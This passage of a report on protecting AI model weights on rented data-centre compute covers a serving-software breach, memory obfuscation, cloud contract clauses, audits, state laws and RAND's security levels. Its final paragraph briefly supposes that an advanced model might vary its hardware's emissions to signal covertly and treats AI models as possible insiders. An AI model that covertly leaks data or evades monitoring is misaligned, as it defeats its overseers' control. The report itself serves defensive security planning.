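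The hardware kept other programs out of the protected area, but it could not protect users from a fault in the approved program, even though nobody broke the encryption or forged a proof.

Miller traces the breach to the flaw in SGLang and two mistakes by NEAR. NEAR had set no password on some of SGLang's administrative functions, and a bug in its own software let an outside request reach one of them. NEAR publishes its code and settings so that anyone can check them. Volunteer reviewers had noted the missing password as early as August, but they missed the bug and the SGLang flaw that made it exploitable. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software underlying services like NEAR's, in 2025. NEAR still needed someone whose job was to act on what outside reviewers found.

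NEAR's models are public, so the attacker had no secret weights to steal. At a frontier developer, the same access could have exposed the weights, because code inside the protected area can read whatever is decrypted there. The risk extends beyond NEAR's set-up, since NVIDIA also ran its speed test on SGLang.

Anthropic's loader would reduce this risk by keeping large serving programs outside the area that can read the weights. An attacker who took over the serving program could send requests to the loader but could not run unsigned code in it. A flaw in the loader would still be very serious, but the loader is small and therefore easier to check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend removing all third-party software that the protected area does not need.

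Phala, another company that sells protected model services, had a simpler failure. Miller reports that the server in Phala's recent breach was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. A model developer can guard against this by having its key service refuse any machine in a debugging or developer mode. Before loading real weights, it should test the refusal by deliberately starting such a machine and confirming that no key arrives.

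### CloakLM's partial alternative

Jain and colleagues say most models run without confidential computing. They propose CloakLM, a software tool that makes stolen memory hard to use on ordinary GPUs. Serving programs normally store a model's weights in long, orderly blocks, so a thief who copies the GPU's memory can work out how the pieces fit together. CloakLM interferes with this in three ways:

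- it loads the model's layers in random order;
- it scatters the weights around the GPU's memory in two-megabyte pieces, and can reshuffle them later;
- it fills spare capacity on the link between processor and GPU with harmless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

The serving program keeps a map of where everything is, so the model works normally.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on NVIDIA L40S GPUs with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. In about eight hours, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model from copied memory without CloakLM, but nothing larger than about 64 megabytes with it. They also simulated an eavesdropper on the link to the GPU, using a small model that sorts inputs into two classes. The eavesdropper's copy of the model was about 90 per cent accurate without CloakLM and about 50 per cent accurate with it, which is no better than guessing.

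CloakLM did not measurably slow the models' answers. Its extra traffic added 9 to 36 seconds to loading time, depending on the model's size, and shuffling the memory took up to three seconds more. This overhead is far lower than that of confidential computing, but CloakLM also provides far less protection.

CloakLM hides the order of the weights without encrypting them, so a thief still gets every weight and can keep trying to recover the order. Jain and colleagues want this to cost more than training a similar model, but their experiment lasted only eight hours and tested one recovery method. A state could spend months on the problem and might find a better method. CloakLM also slows copying. Taking 48 gigabytes from one GPU took over eight minutes instead of 45 seconds. This helps less with a large model, which is spread over many GPUs, because a thief with access to all of them could copy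 from each at the same time.

CloakLM's larger problem on rented machines is that it depends on a trustworthy host. It offers no protection against an attacker who controls the operating system, the virtualisation layer or the firmware and can therefore read the map. Hyperscalers and neoclouds usually control at least one of these. CloakLM is therefore better suited to stopping another tenant, or someone who taps the hardware without controlling the host.

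CloakLM could also be useful alongside confidential computing, which leaves weights unencrypted in the GPU's memory. On machines without confidential computing, it adds an obstacle with little overhead, but it does not justify giving weights to a provider that the developer would not otherwise trust with them.

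## Writing security terms into a compute contract

Even with confidential computing, the provider guards the racks, installs firmware and decides when to tell customers about an intruder. The developer can't do these jobs on someone else's site, but it can make the provider promise to do them, in terms specific enough to check.

NIST covers such promises in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must follow and many companies adopt. Under control SA-4, the buyer writes into the contract which protections it needs, how strong they must be, what evidence the supplier must provide, who is responsible for each part, and what criteria the system must meet before the buyer accepts it. Under control SR-3(3), the buyer ensures that the controls in the main supplier's contract also appear in its subcontractors' contracts, which is known as flow-down. NIST leaves the detailed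 terms to the buyer. Thiergart and colleagues base their draft SL5 standard on SP 800-53 and list flow-down among the draft's main supply-chain measures.

| Clause | Attack or failure it addresses | How to make it checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Named controls | The provider meets a vague "industry standard" but leaves its management network open | List each control with a test and a date |
| Staff vetting | A bribed or coerced engineer | Name the checks and how often to repeat them; require a current list of everyone with access |
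| Location limits | A copy of the weights moves to a site the developer has never assessed | List street addresses and the serial numbers of the machines at each |
| Breach notice | An intruder keeps copying while the provider investigates | Set a number of hours from first suspicion, and test it with a drill |
| Access to logs | The provider alters its records or never keeps them | Require a live copy of door, BMC and administrator logs, with an alarm if it stops |
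| Subcontractor approval | An unknown repair firm gets into the cage | Allow badges only for companies on an agreed list |
| Flow-down | The landlord's contractor has no security duties | Require the signed security pages of each subcontract |
| Deletion on exit | Weights survive on a drive that the provider sells or rents out again | Hold back the last payment until a wiping record arrives for every serial number |
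| Right to suspend | Each company waits for the other to stop a theft | Name who can order a halt, how fast it must happen and who pays |
| Liability cap | The provider saves on security because the customer bears the loss | State a sum, and state that it applies to stolen weights |

The contract also has to grant any right to audit or test the provider, because a customer does not have one automatically.

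### What CoreWeave promised OpenAI and Meta

US public companies have to publish their most important contracts, but they can black out details they treat as confidential and consider immaterial. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which Sam Altman signed in May 2025, covers bare-metal machines. Its December 2023 *Master Services Agreement* with Meta covers a wider range of services.

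| Term | OpenAI, 2025 | Meta, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's access to customer data | Only to comply with the law or a binding official demand, with notice first | Also where necessary to provide the service |
| Security testing by the customer | OpenAI may probe CoreWeave's systems but must hand over the results | No such right in the main text |
| Suspension by CoreWeave | Official orders, agreed maintenance, events outside its control and unpaid bills | Also at its own discretion, to protect its network or do emergency maintenance |
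| Subcontractors | OpenAI approves those doing core work | Meta approves all of them |
| Deletion | "Zero retention", under unpublished standards | On request, after a recovery period of undisclosed length |
| Takeover by a competitor | CoreWeave may transfer the contract in a merger; blacked-out wording follows | Meta may end the contract |

OpenAI's data-access term is unusually strict because it has no exception for repairs or support. But it only governs conduct, so OpenAI would need logs to discover that an engineer had broken it, and the contract's main text gives OpenAI no continuous access to CoreWeave's logs. CoreWeave has to preserve its records and cooperate after an incident, but that doesn't help if the relevant records were never created.

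The published version of OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave leaves out much of what matters for protecting model weights. CoreWeave blacked out its deadline for reporting a breach, the names of the approved subcontractors and the liability caps. The detailed security standards are in an exhibit, of which only the title was published. The main text requires skilled staff but does not mention background checks or name approved sites, though the exhibit or the separate order forms for each purchase could cover either point.

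A developer should settle which security controls the contract will name before signing it. If OpenAI later asks for stricter security than the agreed standards, CoreWeave treats this as a request for a new feature. CoreWeave can refuse if the change is impracticable, and otherwise charges its costs plus a margin.

**Breach notice.** OpenAI has at most 72 hours to tell CoreWeave about an incident that affects CoreWeave. If CoreWeave's undisclosed deadline is the same, a thief copying at about 62 megabits per second could take two terabytes before OpenAI was told. CoreWeave's deadline also runs from when it becomes aware of an incident, not from when it first suspects one. The definition of an incident usefully includes unauthorised entry to a subcontractor's building that is associated with OpenAI's confidential information, even if nobody touched a machine.

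Microsoft's definition of a "Security Incident" for its customers does not include a serious flaw that nobody has yet exploited. Its supplier agreement, where Microsoft is the buyer, defines the term more broadly to include a weakness in a supplier's or subcontractor's security that an attacker is reasonably likely to exploit. A developer could ask its own provider for this broader definition. Under such a clause, Azure customers might have heard about the Entra ID flaw before Microsoft's public notice.

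**Suspension.** CoreWeave has no published right to halt OpenAI's machines on its own when it detects an intruder. The unpublished security standards let OpenAI request a halt. This arrangement protects a training run from a provider's false alarm, but it works only if someone at the developer is available and authorized to request a halt. The public text does not make clear who pays for the idle machines.

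Meta has a different kind of suspension right, which lets it cut off CoreWeave's access to Meta's data if it reasonably concludes that CoreWeave has broken the agreement. A developer that runs its own key service could enforce such a clause by refusing to release more keys, but machines already running would hold readable weights until someone shut them down.

Even less is public about Anthropic's hosting contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) goes through the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's prospectus. They include a chip lease, a credit agreement and financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but Rijo's list contains no contract for cloud services, so outsiders can't tell what Amazon, Google, Microsoft or SpaceX has promised about the weights on its machines.

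### Extending the terms to landlords and repair firms

The developer's contract is only with the neocloud, so the firm that repairs the landlord's cooling has no contractual obligations to the developer, even though its technicians can stand beside the racks.

CoreWeave's contract with Meta comes closer to what NIST asks for. CoreWeave must ensure that every subcontractor expressly accepts all the obligations that apply to its work. In OpenAI's contract, CoreWeave instead accepts liability for its subcontractors' actions as if they were its own, and promises that the approved ones will follow its security standards. Liability gives CoreWeave a reason to choose subcontractors carefully, but it doesn't provide their technicians with instructions.

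Either clause could miss people who can enter the hall or reach the management network. OpenAI's approval right covers only work "materially related" to the service, and CoreWeave can use its own affiliates without asking. A landlord might argue that it rents out space and is not a subcontractor. Neither contract's main text mentions the landlord's own contractors. A safer clause would cover everyone with that access, whoever employs them, and require each company in the chain to impose the same terms on the next.

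The developer can check this by comparing the companies in the door records with the subcontracts it has received. An ordinary audit may not include this comparison. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) has auditors confirm that supplier contracts contain audit requirements and clear liability terms. A developer could pass both checks even if no one had checked whether the cooling firm had signed a subcontract.

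Deletion terms have to bind lenders as well. In October 2026 banks and Blackstone agreed to finance $63 billion of equipment for lease to Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, Broadcom will cover part of any shortfall between the debt and the equipment's sale price if Anthropic fails to pay, so the financiers evidently expect to sell the machines if that happens. The lease should forbid a sale until the developer has wiped every machine or watched someone else do it, and should preserve that right if the developer goes bankrupt.

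### Who can negotiate special terms

The customers known to have obtained special terms from CoreWeave are large. According to CoreWeave (2025), its contracts with OpenAI were worth up to $22.4 billion by September 2025. Meta got CoreWeave to accept Meta's own data protection addendum. Microsoft planned to spend about $10 billion with CoreWeave by the end of the decade. Weinberg and Gardizy report in *Microsoft Is a CoreWeave Rival. It’s Also a Big Customer* that CoreWeave could not have grown so fast without Microsoft.

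A large customer doesn't necessarily get the best version of every clause. In another contract from its filings, CoreWeave agreed to cover third-party claims against the customer after any security incident, except to the extent that the customer caused it. The equivalent clause in OpenAI's contract covers only incidents that CoreWeave caused by breaking its security standards, though separate clauses deal with negligence and breaches of confidentiality. The contracts also have different dates and cover different services, so comparing them can't show how much any customer's bargaining power affected the terms.

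Customers on standard terms carry more of the risk. The terms for ARENA, a CoreWeave service for testing workloads, make the customer responsible for protecting its logins and preventing unauthorised access. OpenAI has a similar duty, except where CoreWeave's own failure let the intruder in. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have long limited their liability in standard cloud terms to roughly a year's fees. They negotiate separately with their largest customers, but rarely publish the resulting terms.

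A shortage of compute weakens even large buyers' bargaining position. According to Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, the company has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". A provider with other customers waiting can turn down one that asks for too much. CoreWeave also has a fallback buyer, because until 2032 Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's other customers leave unused, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025).

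A developer loses most of its remaining bargaining power when it signs. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 per cent of which it could not cancel or would owe whether or not it used the machines. A threat to leave is not very convincing on those terms. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic also acknowledged that relying on a few suppliers could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing.

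Anthropic still has some influence over SpaceX, as a major customer that will soon be able to leave at short notice. A small developer has no such influence over a hyperscaler. With a neocloud, it can at least point to the published contracts to show what CoreWeave has already accepted. It should use its limited bargaining power to get promises that technology can't replace, such as fixed locations, fast breach notice and records of data wiping, and rely on encryption for as much of the rest as possible.

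### Setting a liability cap against the loss

Both CoreWeave contracts have a general liability cap and a separate cap for security failures. All four figures are redacted. Under Meta's contract, a security failure does not count as a breach of confidentiality, for which liability would be uncapped. If a security failure let someone steal its weights, Meta could therefore recover no more than the redacted security cap, and nothing for lost profits.

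OpenAI's position is less clear. CoreWeave's liability is uncapped for breaches of confidentiality, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but the published text lacks Meta's sentence. After a theft, OpenAI would probably argue that CoreWeave had failed to keep the weights confidential, while CoreWeave would argue that it had only fallen short of a security standard. They could also dispute whether a bribed technician's theft was CoreWeave's own misconduct. A developer can avoid the first dispute by stating in the contract that any theft of weights through the provider is a breach of confidentiality.

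Suppose a developer pays a neocloud $4 billion over four and a half years, or about $890 million a year. *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal* (Ludlow, 2025) reported a deal close to this. The table shows how much of an assumed loss the neocloud would repay under three possible caps.

| Assumed loss from stolen weights | Cap of one year's fees | Cap of three years' fees | Cap of the whole contract |
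|---|---|---|---|
| $5.9 billion | 15% | 45% | 67% |
| $20 billion | 4% | 13% | 20% |
| $100 billion | 0.9% | 2.7% | 4% |

The smallest loss is Tom's Hardware's minimum estimate of what Anthropic spent on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The other two are 1 and 5 per cent of the $2 trillion valuation that Reuters says Anthropic was seeking. Nobody knows what a real theft would cost, but the developer would bear most of the loss in nearly every cell.

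A low cap also gives the provider little financial reason to improve its security. The comparison with running one's own site used a $20 billion loss and an illustrative 0.5 per cent yearly chance of theft through a provider. The expected loss is therefore $100 million a year, of which a provider with a cap of one year's fees would bear about $4.4 million. A control that cost $10 million a year and halved the risk would reduce the two companies' combined expected loss by $50 million a year, but the provider's share by only $2.2 million. The cap would have to reach $4 billion, the value of the whole contract, before the provider recovered the cost of the control. Concern for its reputation might persuade the provider to add the control at a lower cap. Otherwise, the developer does better to pay the $10 million itself and name the control in the contract.

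Even a provider's unlimited promise to pay for a theft would not replace prevention. Payment would not recover the stolen weights or stop the thief from running the model. People harmed by the model's misuse would have no claim under the contract. A neocloud that let a frontier model be stolen might also lose its other customers and go bankrupt before it paid.

The developer would also have to prove that the provider was at fault. Even Microsoft could not establish how Storm-0558 had obtained Microsoft's signing key. A customer seeking compensation would have to rely on the provider's records, and a state that had planned the theft carefully might leave few traces in them. If a developer has to choose, a live copy of the provider's logs is therefore usually worth more than a higher liability cap. The copy can help stop a theft in progress, and without it the developer may never be able to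 prove a claim.

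## Checking the provider through certificates, audits and tests

Few providers give customers a live copy of their logs. Most offer compliance reports instead, in which an outside auditor describes or certifies the provider's controls. US cloud companies commonly cite three kinds.

Accounting firms issue SOC 2 reports using criteria written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The provider describes its system and lists its own controls. The auditor judges whether those controls are good enough to keep the provider's promises to customers and, for a Type II report, tests whether they worked over a past period. The auditor of Fragment, a software company, sought "reasonable assurance" on both points, which is less than a guarantee.

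ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate shows that a company has a working routine for finding risks, choosing controls and correcting mistakes. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for vetting cloud services before federal agencies use them.

| | SOC 2 Type II | ISO 27001 | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | Whether the provider's own stated controls worked | Whether the provider's security management meets the standard | Whether a cloud service meets a federal list of controls |
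| Period | Usually the past 6 to 12 months | Usually three years, with a smaller check each year | A first assessment, then one each year |
| Scope | Products, buildings and criteria named in the report | Activities and sites named on the certificate | One named cloud service |
| Who pays the assessor | The provider | The provider | The provider |

### Reading the exclusions

A developer should first check which months a SOC 2 report covers. A report from the British cloud services company ANS (2023) covered six months, and its next, ANS (2024), covered twelve. A report that ends in June is no evidence about December. Providers often fill the gap with a "bridge letter", but Open Exam Prep's *17.4 Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls*, a study guide for accountants, points out that this is only a statement by the provider's management. According to AWS, Amazon keeps the gap short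 by issuing a new twelve-month report twice a year.

A developer should also check that the report covers the product and the building it uses. Amazon's latest report covers 188 services, according to AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026), but new regions are not covered until a later review. CoreWeave names bare metal and its managed Kubernetes service as the products in its SOC 2 report, so a developer that keeps checkpoints in CoreWeave's storage should ask whether the auditor tested the storage too. Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report for Data Center Services* covers 18 sites in Düsseldorf and Frankfurt during 2023. The auditor assessed security and availability but not confidentiality, which is a separate category.

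Providers can also leave their own suppliers out of their audit reports. ANS runs its services on Microsoft's Azure, and its report (ANS, 2025) assumes that Microsoft's controls work without disclosing what they are. A neocloud can "carve out" its landlord in the same way, and the developer then needs the landlord's report for that particular building. CoreWeave says it requires its colocation providers to follow SOC 2 and ISO 27001 throughout their contracts, so it should be able to supply such a report.

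Every SOC 2 report also assumes that customers do certain things themselves, such as removing the accounts of people who have left. In 2024, ANS's management claimed that its controls had met its commitments only if its customers' and suppliers' controls had also worked. The developer should find the report's list of these customer tasks and assign each one to someone on its staff. It should also read the list of failed tests, because an auditor can find several failures and still give a favourable overall opinion.

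An ISO 27001 certificate is short and normally gives no test results. The audit firm Schellman certified Equinix's management system for a scope that includes Smart Hands, Equinix's remote-hands service. The certificate shows that Equinix manages this work under a recognised system, but not how often its technicians departed from the instructions in a ticket.

### Microsoft's five-year FedRAMP review

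Providers pay their assessors, which gives assessors a reason not to press too hard. ProPublica's account of one Microsoft product suggests that this is a real problem. The agency that houses FedRAMP told ProPublica that the arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet ethical and contractual standards.

Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) holds sensitive federal data. In 2020 FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how data moved between its servers and where Microsoft encrypted it. The reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such details. Microsoft called the request too challenging. The reviewers then narrowed it to a single email service, but they never got what they wanted. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams.

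Microsoft's assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, apparently had the same trouble. A former reviewer said both firms had privately told FedRAMP it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet and stands by its official recommendation of GCC High.

FedRAMP gave up on reviewing Microsoft's GCC High in October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions. A new team tried again in 2024 but got through only two of its many services. The team found basic problems with how Microsoft looked for and fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High that December anyway, largely because agencies were already using it, and attached a warning about unknown risks.

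An AI developer has less leverage than the US government, so it should expect providers to refuse some requests too. It should also read the documents behind an authorisation, since in this case the authorisation alone showed none of these doubts.

### State attackers and the provider's own management

None of the three certifies that a provider can withstand an attack by a state. Auditors mostly check whether controls exist and staff follow them, rather than whether a skilled team could get past them. FedRAMP had authorised GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, before Storm-0558 stole officials' email from it in 2023.

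The standards don't fill this gap for AI either. The Foundation for American Innovation found that developers and data centre operators have to improvise their own controls, with no consistent way to assess them. IAPS concluded that AI data centres are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers, and called for a dedicated standard that starts with current best practice and gets stricter in stages.

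The provider's own management is even further outside an audit's scope, because the audit relies on management to describe the system, select the controls and supply the records. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced charges against a former employee of the consultancy Accenture, alleging that she hid a cloud platform's weaknesses from its assessors and told colleagues to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which prosecutors did not charge, says it reported the matter itself. If one employee could mislead assessors in this way, executives who had ordered a theft could probably do so more easily.

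Compliance reports are still useful for ruling providers out. A company that can't produce a current SOC 2 report covering the product and building the developer would use probably lacks basic routines, and the developer can reject it without paying for a deeper investigation.

### What an auditor can find by sampling

Auditors often check a sample of records. Suppose a provider requires a valid ticket for every entry to a data hall, and 3 per cent of entries break the rule. If an auditor picks 60 entries at random, the chance that all of them follow the rule is 0.97⁶⁰, or 16 per cent. The auditor therefore has an 84 per cent chance of finding at least one violation.

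A single deliberate abuse is far harder to find. If one entry out of 10,000 was part of a theft, a sample of 60 has a 0.6 per cent chance (60 ÷ 10,000) of including it. The table gives the chance for larger samples.

| Bad entries among 10,000 | Chance of picking at least one in 60 | Chance of picking at least one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 84% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 | 6% | 65% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 10% |

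Even careless rule-breaking can be more common than a clean sample suggests. If an auditor finds no violations in 60 entries, the true rate could still be as high as 4.9 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, or nearly 500 bad entries out of 10,000.

The sums are also correct only if the auditor chooses the sample and recognises any bad entry in it. Even an auditor who read all 10,000 records would miss a convincing false ticket or an unrecorded visit. Audits are therefore good at finding habitual lapses, such as staff propping doors open or forgetting to close accounts, but poor at finding a carefully hidden theft.

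An auditor can improve the odds by looking where abuse is more likely. If only 200 of the 10,000 entries used an emergency override, and the thief used one, a random sample of 60 of those 200 would have a 30 per cent chance of including the theft. Checking all 200 would be practical and certain to include it.

### Stronger checks, and which ones providers allow

A developer can audit the provider itself only if the contract allows it. In such an audit, the developer chooses the auditor, the questions and the records, so the provider can't steer the audit towards its best sites. The Foundation recommends starting from NIST's strictest general set of controls and writing down where chip networks and management networks need something different. The resulting document would also make a good audit checklist. Hyperscalers generally offer customers their existing reports instead of a visit. Amazon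 has long refused customers tours of its data centres, on the grounds that visitors would get physical access to a site that other customers share.

Customers with less bargaining power can hire an auditor together. European banks have done this with large cloud companies, helped by financial rules that require audit rights over important outsourced services. AI developers have no such rules to rely on, but Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI all rent from SpaceX and could share an auditor there. If ten customers paid for a sample of 600 instead of 60, the chance of picking the single bad entry would rise from 0.6 to 6 per cent. The customers would have to agree on how to keep findings about one developer's cluster from its rivals.

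Unannounced visits stop a provider from preparing for an inspection, but they are unlikely to catch a theft in progress. Suppose inspectors make twelve surprise visits a year, each lasting four hours, and a theft takes two hours at a random time. The chance that a visit overlaps with the theft is about 12 × (4 + 2) ÷ 8,760, or 0.8 per cent. A colocation customer can usually make such visits to its own cage with its own badges, but a hyperscaler that refuses scheduled tours is very unlikely to accept surprise ones.

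A penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in, comes closest to measuring how well a system resists an attacker. On a rented cluster, the most useful test would be to give the specialists an ordinary technician's badge and login and check whether they could reach the BMCs or obtain the key to the weights. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers attack the machines they rent, but not other customers' machines or the shared systems underneath. These limits protect other tenants, but they also rule out testing the control plane, where the Entra ID flaw was. Independent reviewers may not be able to test more than customers can, since NCC Group's review of Amazon's Nitro System involved no hands-on testing. CoreWeave has given OpenAI a contractual right to probe its systems, so a large customer can ask a neocloud for more access. A failed attack shows only that those testers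 could not get in during the time they had, while a state can spend years trying.

Customer-held cameras and logs are better for finding a single abuse, because they run all the time and the provider can't edit them. Colocation companies such as Equinix may approve a customer's camera, but a hyperscaler is unlikely to accept one in a hall full of other customers' servers. The access logs that Microsoft and Google offer can't replace customer-held records, because the providers write them.

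Continuous technical evidence replaces the yearly audit sample with an automatic check of every event. Examples are running attestation at every startup, matching restarts to repair tickets, and testing daily for other tenants on the network. Hyperscalers offer different evidence for different products, and their customers don't normally receive raw BMC or door logs.

Amazon began publishing its SOC reports in a machine-readable format in June 2026, according to AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1 and 2 reports are now available in OSCAL* (2026). This lets software compare successive reports, but each report still covers a past period.

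An automatic check finds only what its rules describe, so the developer still needs people to investigate anything odd. Most developers with a limited budget would probably do best to read the provider's free reports, pay for one penetration test before the weights arrive, and spend the rest on continuous evidence.

### What the law requires of developers

Illinois is the first US state to require large AI developers to have independent audits. Its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The audit requirement applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

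From January 2028, each of these developers must hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as cloud providers do with theirs. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison of state rules by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

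The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. That framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by "internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer that promises little could pass. The requirement also doesn't mention the weights of released models, which are held at the most rented sites.

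California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a similar framework but no audit. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must explain how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The developer also may not make materially false statements about following its framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, doesn't require an audit either, according to Latham & Watkins.

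California has also begun to regulate the auditors. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework that sets expertise and independence requirements for organisations that assess AI systems. A second law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. Suitable auditors may be scarce at first. Latham & Watkins warn that traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI specialists may lack audit experience. An auditor of rented clusters would also need to understand data centres.

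The Illinois and California laws place these duties on whoever trains the model, so they do not cover a neocloud or landlord that only supplies machines or space. SpaceX's xAI and Google could need audits in Illinois as developers, but those audits would cover their own models, not the weights of a tenant such as Anthropic.

The Illinois law may still affect providers indirectly. An auditor must get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, and must assess the developer's internal controls, including which employees and contractors are responsible for carrying them out. An auditor could reasonably ask how the developer supervises a provider that holds unreleased weights, but the audit section does not require the provider to answer or to let the auditor in.

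The developer therefore has to get that access by contract. Anthropic's agreements with Nscale and Lambda run into 2033 and 2034, well past the start of the Illinois audits. A developer signing a long agreement now should require the provider to admit the statutory auditor to the relevant halls, show it the management logs and answer its questions.

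## Whether the highest security levels can be met on sites run by others

A computing agreement that runs into the 2030s will cover models much more capable than today's, some of which may attract the most determined attackers. Before signing, a developer needs to know which of RAND's security levels the site could ever reach. A well-run rented site can plausibly reach SL3. An ordinary cloud region can't reach SL5, and it is disputed whether a specially built site run by another company could.

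### What RAND requires at SL3, SL4 and SL5

Each level adds to the one below it. The table gives the main requirements that RAND set for buildings, people and machines.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Guards or locks at all times; regular sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | More guards and sensors; a log of every entry; no outside devices near the weights | Protection equal to that for the US government's most sensitive secrets; supervision of everyone who enters |
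| Staff | A programme to detect insiders; joint approval of sensitive actions | A stronger insider programme; occasional tests of employees' integrity | Personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |
| Hardware | Separate machines for weights; careful choice of suppliers | Confidential computing; hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Mathematical verification of key parts; parts made in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier |
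| Network | Access to weights only through restricted software | Isolated weight storage; special hardware for every outside connection | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The largest practical change comes between SL3 and SL4. At SL4, a developer can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and RAND warns that this may change how companies set up data centres. The attackers SL4 is meant to stop can run more than 100 operations a year at that level of capability, compared with a handful for those at SL5.

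The requirement in the last row of the table is especially hard to meet on a rented site. A provider's guards, door logs and firmware checks may be independent layers of defense against a hacker, but the same executives control all of them. Against a theft ordered by those executives, they amount to one layer, and the developer has to supply the others.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and argued over details at SL3. At the top two levels they disagreed about the basics. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some insisted on authorising at most a few dozen people to access the weights, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. The upper levels are therefore informed but untested judgements about what would work. In 2024 RAND itself judged that SL5 was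 "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

### The draft SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues turned part of the top level into specific requirements in March 2026. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of published research. They also assume that the operation lasts for years and uses infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades. Its budget is up to $1 billion, or about ten days of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX at December's rate.

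The draft is mainly for a developer close to fully automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a developer to get more of a model's value from internal research than from selling access, so they accept restrictions that would be impossible for a public service.

The developer keeps its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The network can link several buildings, but each link must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a hidden flaw. Only isolated groups of machines within the network, called "weight enclaves", have direct access to the weights. Each enclave must fit in one building and can run only tested and signed code. Researchers can't write and run code interactively there. Experiments designed by AI models run elsewhere on the network, without access to the weights.

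Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave, so that even an undetected thief would take too long to copy a model. Larger transfers must use encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the speed limit could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and they leave its value to each developer.

A lower limit makes the weights take longer to copy, but it also lets fewer AI agents send their output through the same connection. The table shows the copying time and the number of agents at three possible limits, assuming two terabytes of weights, four bytes per token and 50 tokens a second per agent.

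| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy two terabytes | Agents whose full output would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobits per second | About 5 years | About 60 |
| 1 megabit per second | About 6 months | About 600 |
| 10 megabits per second | About 19 days | About 6,000 |

An attacker who can wait for years could defeat the two higher limits if nobody noticed. Under the lowest limit, copying the model would probably take longer than the model stays valuable, but that limit allows little outbound traffic for a company that wants thousands of AI researchers. The draft suggests sending less data by removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave, or by sending out only high-level plans for less capable models to carry out. A thief who used the whole connection would crowd out legitimate traffic, which should be noticeable. But a thief could reduce the amount to copy by storing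 each weight less precisely.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, and judging by the table, both sides seem partly right. A limit can protect weights very well if most of the work stays inside the enclave, but it severely hampers work that has to leave.

The limit does not protect research secrets, which can be a few lines of code. Another RAND report sets out five separate security levels for these secrets, with strict separation of who knows what as a core principle.

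### Buildings, racks and chips

For buildings, the draft borrows from ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms used to handle their most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that blocks sound and radio signals. Wireless devices are banned, and so are windows unless safety codes require them. The power supply needs its own filtering so that nobody can learn secrets from changes in the current. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets.

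The draft requires racks that handle the protected models to have 100 decibels of shielding across a wide range of frequencies, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. It leaves open whether a weaker specification would be enough. One reason it gives for the shielding is that an advanced model might deliberately vary its machine's emissions to send messages out. Thiergart and colleagues count AI models as possible insiders, although this version has no measures specifically for them.

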